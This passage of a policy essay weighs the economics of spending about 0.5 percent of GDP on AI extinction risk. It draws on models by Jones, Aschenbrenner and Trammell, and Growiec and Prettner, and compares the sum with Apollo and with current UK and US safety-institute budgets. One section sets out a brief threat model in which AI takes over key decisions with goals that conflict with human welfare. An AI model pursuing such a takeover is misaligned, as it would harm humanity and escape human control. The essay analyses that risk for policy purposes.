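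| Tournament AI specialists, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.4% | Yes | No |
| 2023 survey median | 5% | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| 2024 survey median | 10% | 1% | Yes | No |
| Jones's central case, ten years | 1% | 1% | Yes | No |
| Hubinger, ten years | 10% | 10% | Yes | Yes |

Only Hubinger's estimate exceeds the threshold when the units are consistent. But spreading the risk evenly over time may understate the near-term risk the survey respondents had in mind. In the 2024 survey, their median estimate for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2042, so much of the danger could come within twenty years. If the full 10 percent risk fell within that period, it would be about 5 percent per decade, well above the threshold.

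More of the groups' risk estimates would justify the spending if the money worked better than Jones assumes. At a risk of 1 percent per decade, it would have to work about two and a half times as well, and at 0.4 percent, about six times as well. Neither assumption is unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about how effective the spending would be.

If the superforecasters' figure for 2050 is right, spending 0.5 percent of GDP for ten years would not be worth the money even if it removed all the risk in that decade. The spending has to remove about 0.04 percentage points of risk, and the coming decade holds only about 0.01 points if their figure is spread evenly over the years. The requirement is easier to meet if research done now keeps people safer for the rest of the century, because the spending would then have to remove about a ninth of the 0.38 percent risk they see over that longer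 period, before any discounting of later benefits.

A smaller programme could be worth funding even at the superforecasters' estimate of the risk. Removing half of a 0.01 percent risk would be worth about $170 billion to Americans. It would cost $500 million at $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points, the top of the range Linch gives.

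## Whether one fixed share can stay right over time

Jones's rule for the best budget also shows when a share that is right today will still be right later. For a danger that could strike in any year, the rule is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is again the elasticity of risk, δ is now a yearly risk, and v stands for the value of life. A share of 0.5 percent is optimal when the three terms multiply to about 0.005. An elasticity of 0.028, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption would do it. (The elasticity is below the 0.04 needed earlier for a 1 percent risk over a decade because this danger doesn't wait ten years, so people have more life left to protect.)

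For 0.5 percent to stay optimal, the product has to stay at 0.005. The terms can change only if their changes cancel out, and there is no general reason to expect that they will. If the risk falls by 3 percent a year, for example, either v or η has to rise by about 3 percent a year.

### Does safety become more valuable as people get richer?

The budget in dollars already grows with the economy under a fixed share. Rising income changes the best share only if the value of life grows faster or slower than income.

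In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about six years of consumption and shows how that ratio changes with income. It rises because people who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, but an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they have. If θ is 2, the value he later used in his spending model, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's level. When consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth 13 years of consumption, and a best share of 0.5 percent rises to about 1.1 percent. If θ is 1, the same doubling raises the ratio only from 6 to about 6.7, and the best share to 0.56 percent.

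Robert Hall and Jones applied this reasoning to health care in 2007. According to Aschenbrenner's summary in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), they found that under a wide range of standard preferences, buying more days of life becomes more attractive relative to consuming more each day as people grow richer. Jones extended the idea to dangerous technologies in "Life and Growth" (2016), where a rich society may accept slower consumption growth for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites two trends that fit this view, the large rise in health care's share of spending and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. Neither trend is strong evidence about extinction. Health spending can also rise because populations age or treatments become more expensive, and patients mostly buy care for themselves.

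By contrast, several studies Lashkari cites estimate the income elasticity of the VSL at about 0.5 to 1, so a 10 percent rise in income raises the VSL by about 5 to 10 percent. If income doubled, a best share of 0.5 percent would stay the same at an elasticity of 1 and fall to about 0.35 percent at an elasticity of 0.5.

In Jones's framework, the income elasticity of the VSL equals θ plus the reciprocal of the value of a year of life. If that value is 6, Lashkari's range implies a θ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. Jones's θ of 2 implies an elasticity of about 2.2, so a 10 percent rise in income would raise the VSL by more than 20 percent.

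The two sets of numbers come from different behaviour. Macroeconomists estimate θ from choices such as how people spread consumption over time and how much they work. VSL studies look at what people with different incomes pay for safety. The standard formula uses one parameter for both, but the same value may not fit both. Growiec and Prettner, who use this formula in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that nobody knows how people's willingness to shift consumption over time relates to their caution about existential risk. They suggest a more general formula that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time.

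The VSL studies seem the better guide here, because they measure how payments for safety change with income, though they are weaker evidence about an economy several times richer than any that exists. If the elasticity is close to 1, economic growth alone gives no reason to change the share. This is probably the best economic argument for a fixed percentage, but it depends on the risk staying the same.

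### What a fixed share does to the risk

Aschenbrenner's paper examines what happens if a society commits to a fixed share. He assumes that consumption brings danger with it, through emissions or more powerful AI for example, while safety spending reduces the danger:

δ = constant × C^ε × H^(−η)

C is total consumption and H is total safety spending. Risk rises by ε percent when C rises by 1 percent, and falls by η percent when H rises by 1 percent. If income per person grows at rate g and population at rate n, then under a fixed share C and H both grow at g + n, so risk grows at (ε − η) × (g + n).

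With a fixed share, the risk therefore falls only if safety spending reduces it more strongly than consumption increases it. That is unlikely if the elasticity of risk with respect to safety spending is as low as 0.028. If the danger grows in proportion to consumption and total output grows by 2.5 percent a year, the risk rises by about 2.4 percent a year and doubles in less than 30 years. The safety budget also doubles in that time but hardly slows the increase.

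When consumption creates risk, the best share at any given moment is also higher, because giving up consumption now reduces the risk directly. Aschenbrenner's version of Jones's rule, which gives the share of workers employed in safety, divides the right-hand side by 1 − εδv. With the numbers above and ε equal to 1, this raises the best share from 0.5 to about 0.6 percent.

His results also show how special the case for a permanent share is. Suppose safety spending is the stronger of the two forces, so that η is larger than ε. The dividing line is then

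θ = 1 + (η − ε) × (g + n)/g

If θ is above this value, the best share keeps rising until nearly all workers and scientists work on safety. If θ is below it, the best share shrinks towards zero, because a growing economy becomes safer even while devoting a smaller share of its resources to safety. The best share can settle in between only if θ equals this value exactly. With income growing by 2 percent a year, population by 0.5 percent and θ at 2, a 1 percent increase in both consumption and safety spending would have to reduce the risk by exactly 0.8 percent.

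### A risk that climbs and then falls

Aschenbrenner later revised the model with the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. In the new version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology A grow at a steady rate g and describe safety policy with a single number, x, the fraction of potential consumption that people still consume. The rest, 1 − x, is what they give up for safety. The two main equations are

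C = A × x and δ = constant × A^α × x^β

The model rests on three assumptions. First, new technology makes the world more dangerous, so α is above zero. Second, β is larger than α, so a society can reduce the risk without becoming poorer if it puts all of its growth into safety. Third, β is above 1, so safety measures have diminishing returns.

A planner who discounts the future chooses x at each date. At first people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the planner spends nothing on safety, so the risk rises at rate αg. Once people are rich enough, the planner begins to cut x. If θ is above 1, consumption continues to grow but the risk eventually falls, at a long-run rate of

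g × (β − α)(θ − 1)/(β + θ − 1)

The resulting curve, in which risk rises and then falls, is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

In their illustration, θ is 1.5, g is 2 percent, α is 1 and β is 2. The yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. In the long run, x, the fraction of potential consumption that people keep for themselves, falls by 1.2 percent a year, halving about every 58 years. The best safety share approaches 100 percent, though consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year.

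In this example, spending a fixed 0.5 percent of GDP would lower the risk by only about 1 percent, and six months of technological growth would undo that reduction. But the planner's best share today is zero, so the example doesn't support spending 0.5 percent now either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this delayed start potentially unappealing and attribute it to their assumption that the first safety measures have only a limited effect. If the first measures were extremely productive, spending would begin at once, but the long-run path would stay the same. They also chose some parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the dates are not forecasts.

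The model complicates counting lost growth as mitigation spending, because a general slowdown keeps humanity at each dangerous stage for longer and delays the point at which people can afford more safety. In the illustration, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version, concludes in its abstract that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This is an argument against slowing everything down, not against restricting one dangerous technology, and it depends on governments responding well to the danger as they get richer. If risk comes from developing technologies rather than from having them, faster growth can raise or lower the total risk.

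### Spending before the danger passes

If the danger is temporary, most of the money should be spent while the danger lasts. Spending 0.5 percent of GDP every year for a century costs half a year's GDP in total, if growth and discounting cancel out. The same money would pay for 5 percent a year over ten years. If nine-tenths of the risk falls in the first decade, the century-long programme spends nine-tenths of its money after most of the danger has passed.

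In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool to calculate such schedules for philanthropic funders concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They tentatively conclude that these funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35 percent under some views about when AGI will arrive.

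These are percentages of accumulated wealth, not GDP. NunoSempere estimates that people concerned with existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion available, so the percentages amount to between $150 million and about $5 billion a year, at most 0.02 percent of US GDP. A funder who spends 35 percent of what remains each year, and earns nothing on the rest, has 12 percent left after five years. Spending that fast makes sense if the money will be useless after AGI arrives. A government collects new taxes every year and can borrow, so it can more easily spend heavily at the start and still be able to act later.

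Waiting is also useful, because people may learn how serious the danger is. Lashkari sketches an extension of Jones's model in which society decides each period how much AI to use and how much to spend on safety, while it receives new information about a possible disaster. A government in that position would start early on work that takes years, such as training researchers, and save some money for problems that nobody has identified yet. Neither a constant share of GDP nor a single early burst of spending does this well.

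The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the "time of perils" assumption that the danger is temporary. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he emphasises that people have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. His paper *High risk, low reward*, summarised by Harris (2023), challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

Removing this century's extinction risk secures a vast future only if later centuries are much safer than this one. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1 percent in every century, the expected number rises from 99 to 100, so the gain is again one century.

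This objection mainly weakens arguments that rely on future generations. It matters much less for people alive today, who would pay to protect their remaining years whatever happens in 2500. It also strengthens the case for a permanent share, because a danger that never passes gives no reason to concentrate spending in the first decade.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the danger to pass, which is that richer societies buy more safety. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current draft avoids his criticism. But their argument requires θ to be above 1. If θ is 1 or lower, the risk in their model never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The VSL studies that Lashkari cites imply a θ below 1, so anyone who uses them to defend a constant share can't also rely on this argument to expect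 a safe future.

### A constant share by construction

The permanent sacrifice of consumption that Growiec and Prettner calculate is also a fixed share. To describe the danger it would remove, they divide the route to catastrophe into four steps and give each a probability: transformative AI arrives (p1), it takes over the most important decisions (p2), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p3), or its goals are right at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change (p4). The total probability is

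p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four are one half, the result is 19 percent. The table gives the permanent payments for several dangers, assuming a 3 percent discount rate, 30 percent annual growth after the takeover, and θ equal to 1.

| Danger once AI has taken over | Consumption worth giving up every year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
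| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later | 94% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, plus 1% 50 years later | 25% |

With a discount rate of 5 percent, the first figure drops from 92 to 27 percent, because people care much less about what happens a century from now. The payments are so large partly because the planner is protecting very high future consumption as well as ordinary life. If consumption never grew, the published results imply a payment of about 66 percent to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

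All these payments apply after AI has taken over, including the 10 percent figure based on Yann LeCun's views, which uses the last row's chance of catastrophe, about 2 percent. In the scenario that *The Economics of p(doom)* matches to LeCun's estimate, AI has only a 0.5 percent chance of both arriving and taking over, so the overall risk is 0.01 percent. Someone who does not yet know whether a takeover will happen would give up about 0.14 percent of consumption, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. The same adjustment for the superforecasters' scenario, where the chance of a takeover is 2 percent, gives about 5.4 percent of consumption. The adjusted figures do not appear in the paper, and Growiec and Prettner stress that the probabilities of the separate steps are their own illustrations, not the experts' views.

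The payments are constant because the calculation solves for one percentage that people would accept paying forever. It doesn't compare a constant payment with one that starts high and falls, so it isn't evidence that a fixed share is the best way to pay.

### Why separate shares do not simply add up

A government that agreed to spend 0.5 percent of GDP on AI risk might face similar requests for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. In 2015 economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that the case for averting one catastrophe depends on which others society faces and decides to avert, so evaluating each threat separately can give the wrong answer.

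Suppose ending either of two threats would be worth a third of consumption. If θ is 2, ending both is worth only half of consumption, not two-thirds, because people are already poorer from paying to end the first threat when they pay to end the second. Now suppose ending each threat costs 30 percent of consumption. Ending either one alone is worthwhile, but ending both would cost 60 percent of consumption and be worth only 50 percent, so the government should end only one.

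When the threats can end humanity, a second effect works in the opposite direction, because protection against one danger is worth more to people who will not die from another. If two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent. Removing the other then raises it to 100 percent.

Both effects are small for budgets and risks near the benchmark. Two threats that each justify 0.5 percent of consumption together justify 0.995 percent, and ten of them justify about 4.8 percent. Double counting is a bigger problem at this scale. For example, wastewater monitoring protects against both natural and engineered pandemics, so separate budgets for the two might both include its cost.

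A fixed share naturally suits the catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck study, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner note are equivalent to losing some percentage of consumption. In the standard models, the fraction of income that people would pay to avoid such a loss does not depend on how rich they are. But extinction takes away life itself, whose value relative to consumption may change as people get richer. Aschenbrenner adds that these models assume a constant permanent tax can avert each catastrophe, which holds only if the danger doesn't grow or shrink with the size of the economy.

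### Half a percent after ten years

Suppose 0.5 percent of US GDP, or $155 billion, is the right amount today. Jones uses 2 percent as the normal American growth rate per person and 10 percent for an economy transformed by AI. After ten years, not counting inflation, 0.5 percent of GDP would be about $189 billion at 2 percent growth and $402 billion at 10 percent. If pay in safety work rises with the rest of the economy, the larger budget would cover no more people than $155 billion does now.

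The table shows the best share after those ten years under three views of how the VSL changes with income, assuming the elasticity of risk stays the same.

| Yearly risk after ten years | Growth | VSL elasticity of 0.5 | VSL elasticity of 1 | Jones's θ of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 2% | 0.23% | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| Half of today's | 10% | 0.16% | 0.25% | 0.71% |
| Same as today's | 2% | 0.45% | 0.50% | 0.63% |
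| Same as today's | 10% | 0.31% | 0.50% | 1.4% |
| Twice today's | 2% | 0.90% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Twice today's | 10% | 0.62% | 1.0% | 2.8% |

At ordinary growth rates, changes in risk affect the best share much more than changes in income do. If the risk stays the same and growth is 2 percent, the best share stays between 0.45 and 0.63 percent, close enough to 0.5 that a government could keep the same share for a decade. If the risk halves or doubles, 0.5 percent is far from the best share under every view of the VSL. At 10 percent growth, the disagreement about the VSL matters too, and the best budget ranges from about $125 billion, less than today's, to more than $2.2 trillion.

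The growing budget alone would do little to control the risk. With an elasticity of 0.028, ten years of growth at 10 percent a year raises spending to 2.6 times its starting level and lowers the risk by less than 3 percent. A 3 percent increase in the underlying danger over the same period would more than offset that reduction.

Fast growth may also increase the risk of extinction. In one version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk however quickly it happens, which they say is essentially what Jones assumes in his work on AI and growth. The yearly risk is then five times as high at 10 percent growth as at 2 percent. If 0.5 percent was the right share at 2 percent growth and the VSL rises in line with income, the best share at 10 percent growth is about 2.5 percent, though the same technological progress takes only a fifth as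 long. A government facing that kind of risk would do better to tie its safety budget to the pace of AI development than to the size of the economy.

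## What would count as spending, and what 0.5 percent would buy

A government cannot tell whether it spends 0.5 percent of GDP on reducing extinction risk until it decides what to count. Deciding is hard because most things that make AI safer also serve other purposes.

Technical safety research is the least controversial item, but a company's research spending can overstate what society gives up. If a company spends $1 billion on making its model follow instructions more reliably, then earns back $600 million because customers prefer it, the net cost of safety is $400 million. Security spending needs a similar adjustment because AI companies would protect their models from thieves even if nobody worried about extinction. Only spending on the extra protection belongs in the total.

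Testing and inspection have a direct cost, and a larger one if they delay a release. Suppose a company employs 200 testers at $500,000 each and holds back a model that would have earned $4 billion in the meantime. It spends $100 million on testing and loses about forty times that from the delay. Society's loss is somewhere between the two, because many customers will use an older model or a competitor's instead.

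What companies pay for staff, records and outside audits to comply with safety rules counts as mitigation spending, because it uses up resources. Fines and taxes don't count, because they only move money to a government, which can spend it on something else. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. The tax payments would not be mitigation spending, but the research would be, and so would any output lost because companies bought fewer chips.

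The total depends most on whether defences against engineered pathogens count. One danger Jones describes is that an AI as skilled as the best biochemists could invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. Vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring would help against such a virus, whoever designed it. In Shulman and Thornley's package, AI safety and governance cost at most $1 billion a year, while the whole package, most of it for pandemics, costs up to $40 billion. The total can therefore be forty times larger if it includes the whole package rather than only AI safety and governance. If the pandemic measures pay for themselves by preventing ordinary outbreaks, as Shulman and Thornley argue, their net cost is zero or less, although they still need funding in the budget.

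Lashkari compares AI with climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete. Even there, the estimate he cites for US spending on mitigation and prevention is 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

### When safety means slower AI

The largest item that could count as spending is the output lost by slowing AI development. Jones's figure of 4 percent of GDP for Covid-19 was also lost output, so a comparison with an AI programme should count lost output for both.

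Gilson attributes the pandemic loss to lockdowns and other health measures, while Jones's paper emphasises individuals who cut back their own activity. People could protect themselves from a virus by staying at home, but nobody can protect themselves from a dangerous AI system that way.

Leaving out lost output would make some measures look almost free. For example, requiring companies to prove one model safe before training a larger one costs the regulator little but could cost the economy a great deal. As Lashkari points out, most of the measures in one prominent proposal would affect AI development in some way. Platypus Economics uses Wolfers's example of airbags, which don't change how a car drives, to ask whether AI safety can leave AI's performance unchanged. Unlike vaccines or better locks on data centres, a cap on model capabilities has to affect performance.

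To estimate the cost of a delay, suppose that AI speeds up growth for ten years, after which growth returns to normal. Delaying the boom by one year keeps output lower for the whole ten years, until the delayed economy catches up. Without the boom, let the US economy grow by 2.3 percent a year, the forecast by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 2026 and 2027 in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If growth during the boom is g, the fraction of GDP lost each year is

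1 − 1.023/(1 + g)

In the modest case below, AI adds one percentage point to growth. In the fast case, growth reaches 10 percent, as in Jones's earlier work. The last row uses a value of $10 million per life and GDP of $96,000 per person, which is the IMF's latest figure for US GDP divided by 340 million people.

| Cost of a one-year delay | Modest case, 3.3% growth | Fast case, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
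| GDP lost each year for ten years | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Yearly loss at today's GDP | About $320 billion | About $2.3 trillion |
| Multiple of the 0.5% benchmark | 1.9 | 14 |
| Length of delay that costs 0.5% | About 6 months | About 25 days |
| Cut in extinction risk needed to break even | 0.09 points | 0.7 points |

If lost output counts as spending, a six-month delay would use up the entire benchmark in the modest case, leaving nothing to pay researchers, and a delay of less than four weeks would do so in the fast case. These figures are rough because they leave out growth during the decade, which would raise the dollar losses, and the fact that richer people value an extra dollar less. If AI raised growth permanently, the loss would continue after the tenth year because the delayed economy would never catch up.

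Whether the break-even reductions are achievable depends on what people do with the extra year. If they learn nothing and the same danger arrives a year later, the benefit is small. Postponing a 1 percent risk by a year gives each person a 1 percent chance of one more year of life. At $250,000 for a year of life, that is worth $2,500 per person. The cost per person is about $9,300 in the modest case and $67,000 in the fast one. Postponement alone would be worth the cost only if the risk were above roughly 4 percent in the modest case or 27 percent in the fast one.

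A delay could also lead to more deaths, because in one of Jones's scenarios AI halves death rates from disease. About 3 million Americans die each year, so getting those benefits a year late could mean up to 1.5 million additional deaths that year. The delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.44 percentage points to save as many Americans in expectation, though most people who die of disease are old and have fewer years left.

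A pause in training the most powerful models should cost less than the table suggests, though, because companies would still be finding uses for the models they already have. If half of the extra growth came from those models, the lost output would be about half as large.

Wolfers thinks Americans should get more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the investment so far is "only a year or two of GDP growth". At 2.3 percent growth a year, that is about $750 billion to $1.5 trillion, or five to nine years of spending at the benchmark. This is a good answer to investors who fear for money already spent, since building faster won't recover it, but it leaves out the future output in the table, which is the main cost of a slowdown.

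### The benchmark in different economies

The IMF's October 2026 forecasts, reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put US GDP at $32.64 trillion this year. Half a percent of that is $163 billion, slightly more than the $155 billion based on Gilson's figure. The UK figure comes from the same IMF forecasts, reported in 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026). The European Union figure comes from an IMF forecast from a year earlier, reported in Statistics Times' *United States vs EU economy* (2026).

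| Economy | GDP in 2026 | 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.64 trillion | $163 billion |
| European Union | $22.5 trillion | $113 billion |
| China | $21.55 trillion | $108 billion |
| United Kingdom | $4.27 trillion | $21 billion |
| World | More than $128 trillion | More than $640 billion |

These conversions use market exchange rates, so a weaker pound would shrink the British figure in dollars even if the government's budget in pounds stayed the same.

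### Compared with Apollo and other large programmes

Half a percent of GDP is slightly more than the United States spent on either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. Each reached 0.4 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but its figures fit 1945 better. If the project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP, federal spending would have been about 40 percent of GDP, which is a wartime level.

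Apollo raises the same problem of definition. In 1966 it received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. NASA's total was roughly 0.6 percent of GDP, which is above the 0.5 percent benchmark, but Apollo alone was below it.

In dollars, the benchmark is much larger than either programme because the economy has grown so much. All fourteen years of Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 prices, or very roughly $150 billion today, which is less than one year of spending at the benchmark. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 prices or, with a similar adjustment, about a fifth of one benchmark year.

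Other government spending gives a better sense of whether the country could afford it. Defence takes about 3 percent of US GDP, six times the benchmark. The National Institutes of Health, which fund much of America's medical research, have a budget of just under $50 billion, less than a third of the benchmark. Total federal spending on research and development reached almost 2 percent of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

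Private spending on AI is larger still. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the capital spending that the four companies planned after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have since raised their plans. The original $725 billion equals 2.2 percent of US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad and some pays for things other than AI. To raise the full 0.5 percent of GDP, a tax on this spending would have to take about 22 cents of every dollar, even if the companies did not cut back in response.

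| Spending | Share of US GDP | At 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Federal energy research, peak year (1980) | 0.1% | $33 billion |
| National Institutes of Health | 0.15% | Just under $50 billion |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $131 billion each |
| The 0.5 percent benchmark | 0.5% | $163 billion |
| Climate mitigation and prevention (Lashkari) | 0.6–1.2% | $196–392 billion |
| All federal research and development, 1964 | Almost 2% | About $650 billion |
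| Planned capital spending by four technology companies | 2.2% | $725 billion |
| Defence | About 3% | About $1 trillion |

The United States can clearly afford half a percent, but it is less clear how much the money would achieve. The country's earlier energy programme is a warning. It quickly expanded energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, but most people consider the results less successful than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. The Congressional Research Service points to two differences. The bomb and Moon programmes each had a single concrete goal, while energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for bombs and rockets, whereas new energy technology had to appeal to private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, one venture of the period, backed large projects that industry thought too risky, and closed in 1986 after oil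 prices fell.

Most AI safety work looks more like energy research. Engineers could test whether a bomb worked, but no similar test can show whether the probability of extinction has fallen, and researchers depend on private companies to adopt what they discover. Pathogen defence is closer to Apollo, because a government can order a stockpile of masks or a network of wastewater monitors, check that it works and use it.

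### Who would do the work

If a post in AI safety costs $500,000 a year, including pay, office costs and some computing, the American benchmark would fund about 326,000 posts, or 310,000 at the older figure of $155 billion. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical problems and 500 on governance and other non-technical work. The benchmark would pay for almost 300 times that total, though the field has probably grown since then.

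Buying more computing would reduce the number of people needed. Half of the benchmark would buy about $82 billion of computing, a ninth of what the four technology companies plan to invest. The other half would still pay for 163,000 posts.

These ratios depend on definitions too. A count of AI safety researchers would probably leave out an engineer who secures a company's data centre or a virologist who works on vaccines, but a broad definition of mitigation would include both. A government could hire many such engineers and virologists from existing industries, but it would have to train most of the AI safety researchers.

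### How fast the spending could grow

Apollo went from a decision by Congress in 1961 to peak funding in 1966, helped by the rapid growth in federal research that was already under way. The Manhattan Project grew faster than its planners expected. They first estimated about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost through 1946 was $2.2 billion, nearly fifteen times as much. Funding for both programmes, and for energy research, fell quickly after its peak, so none of the three is a precedent for spending a permanent share of GDP.

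AI safety would start from a much smaller base. McAleese estimated that 400 people worked in the field in 2022, which implies growth of about 40 percent a year to reach 1,100 in 2025. At that pace, the workforce would take about 17 years to reach 326,000. Even if it doubled every year, it would take more than eight.

The next table shows a gradual build-up on Apollo's timetable, with the budget rising by 0.1 percent of GDP each year. It assumes that the workforce starts at 1,100 people and can double every year, and that GDP stays at its 2026 level.

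| Year | Share of GDP | Total budget | AI safety workers | Their cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $33 billion | 2,200 | $1.1 billion |
| 2 | 0.2% | $65 billion | 4,400 | $2.2 billion |
| 3 | 0.3% | $98 billion | 8,800 | $4.4 billion |
| 4 | 0.4% | $131 billion | 17,600 | $8.8 billion |
| 5 | 0.5% | $163 billion | 35,200 | $17.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures cost almost $32 billion a year, so those measures and the AI safety workers would use up nearly all of the first year's budget. By the fifth year, the same two items would leave about $114 billion unspent. The government would have to spend that money on computing, security, compliance or much larger pathogen defences, or count output lost to a slowdown as spending. Even if the workforce doubled every year, a country could reach 0.5 percent within five years only by defining spending broadly.

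Spending the money faster could also cause harm. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's forum post would be "very concerned" if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on AI risk, because many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Agencies also need staff to choose projects and check results. Blevins, Angert and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, warn that staff cuts may affect how US agencies carry out their 2026 research budgets, even if Congress maintains or increases the funding. A government could therefore approve each increase only after it has filled the previous year's posts with qualified people and outside reviewers have found the work useful.

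That caution means less work gets done in time if the danger arrives on a fixed date. Suppose the workforce doubles every year until it fills all 326,000 posts, and the danger arrives after ten years. The programme would spend about $607 billion on AI safety workers over the decade, or 37 percent of what it would have spent at full size throughout, and more than three-quarters of that would come in the last three years. Starting a year later would save only $1.1 billion in first-year spending but lose a full year of work by 326,000 people before the danger arrives.

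## What governments spend, and why it is so little

Even the first step of that build-up, 0.1 percent of GDP, is more than 3,000 times the budget of the federal office that tests advanced AI models. That office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and the 2026 and 2027 budget papers use the older name. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It received the same sum in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

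Britain spends about eight times as much. Its science ministry planned £66 million for the country's AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). The ministry describes this as enough to maintain current operations, but a budget held flat for four years will shrink after inflation.

The shares below use 2026 GDP, with a pound worth about $1.34.

| Programme | Year | Amount | What it covers | Share of GDP |
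|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million ($89 million) | Testing AI models and research on their risks | 0.002% |
| UK AI Security Institute, plan | Each year to 2029/30 | £60 million ($81 million) | The same | 0.002% |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Testing and standards for AI models | 0.00003% |
| CAISI, budget request | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | The same, with more work on Chinese models | 0.00009% |
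| All NIST research on AI, including CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $55 million | Research, measurement and testing | 0.0002% |
| The 0.5 percent benchmark, US | Each year | $163 billion | All mitigation spending | 0.5% |

For every $1 million of output, Britain spends about $19 on its institute and the United States spends about 31 cents on CAISI. The 0.5 percent benchmark would require $5,000.

Other governments fund this kind of work too, through the European Union's AI Office and institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Even if together they spent ten times as much as Britain spends on its institute, the total would be under $1 billion, while 0.5 percent of world GDP is about $640 billion.

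Some public money for AI safety goes through other agencies. The $55 million figure for NIST comes from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding of the agency's AI work. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in safety research grants from the National Science Foundation. In March 2025, the UK government opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers through its institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also has a programme called Safeguarded AI. Even if the agency spent its entire 2026/27 budget of £220 million on AI safety, Britain's spending on it would reach about 0.009 percent of GDP.

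The American figures also include work with other purposes. In Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), the first reason for expanding CAISI is to speed up innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. The same request covers tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which are closer to the subject here. (The presentation puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million, slightly above the figure in the press.)

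Both countries spend far more on promoting AI. The British research funder UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The planned budget for the AI Security Institute over the same period is £240 million. The $5 billion American pledge reported in Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) is 500 times CAISI's yearly budget.

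### After the incidents of 2026

In October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million in AI funding, mostly for defence against health and security threats, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had increased pressure on governments to act.

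HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure
- £60 million for AI-based cyber defences

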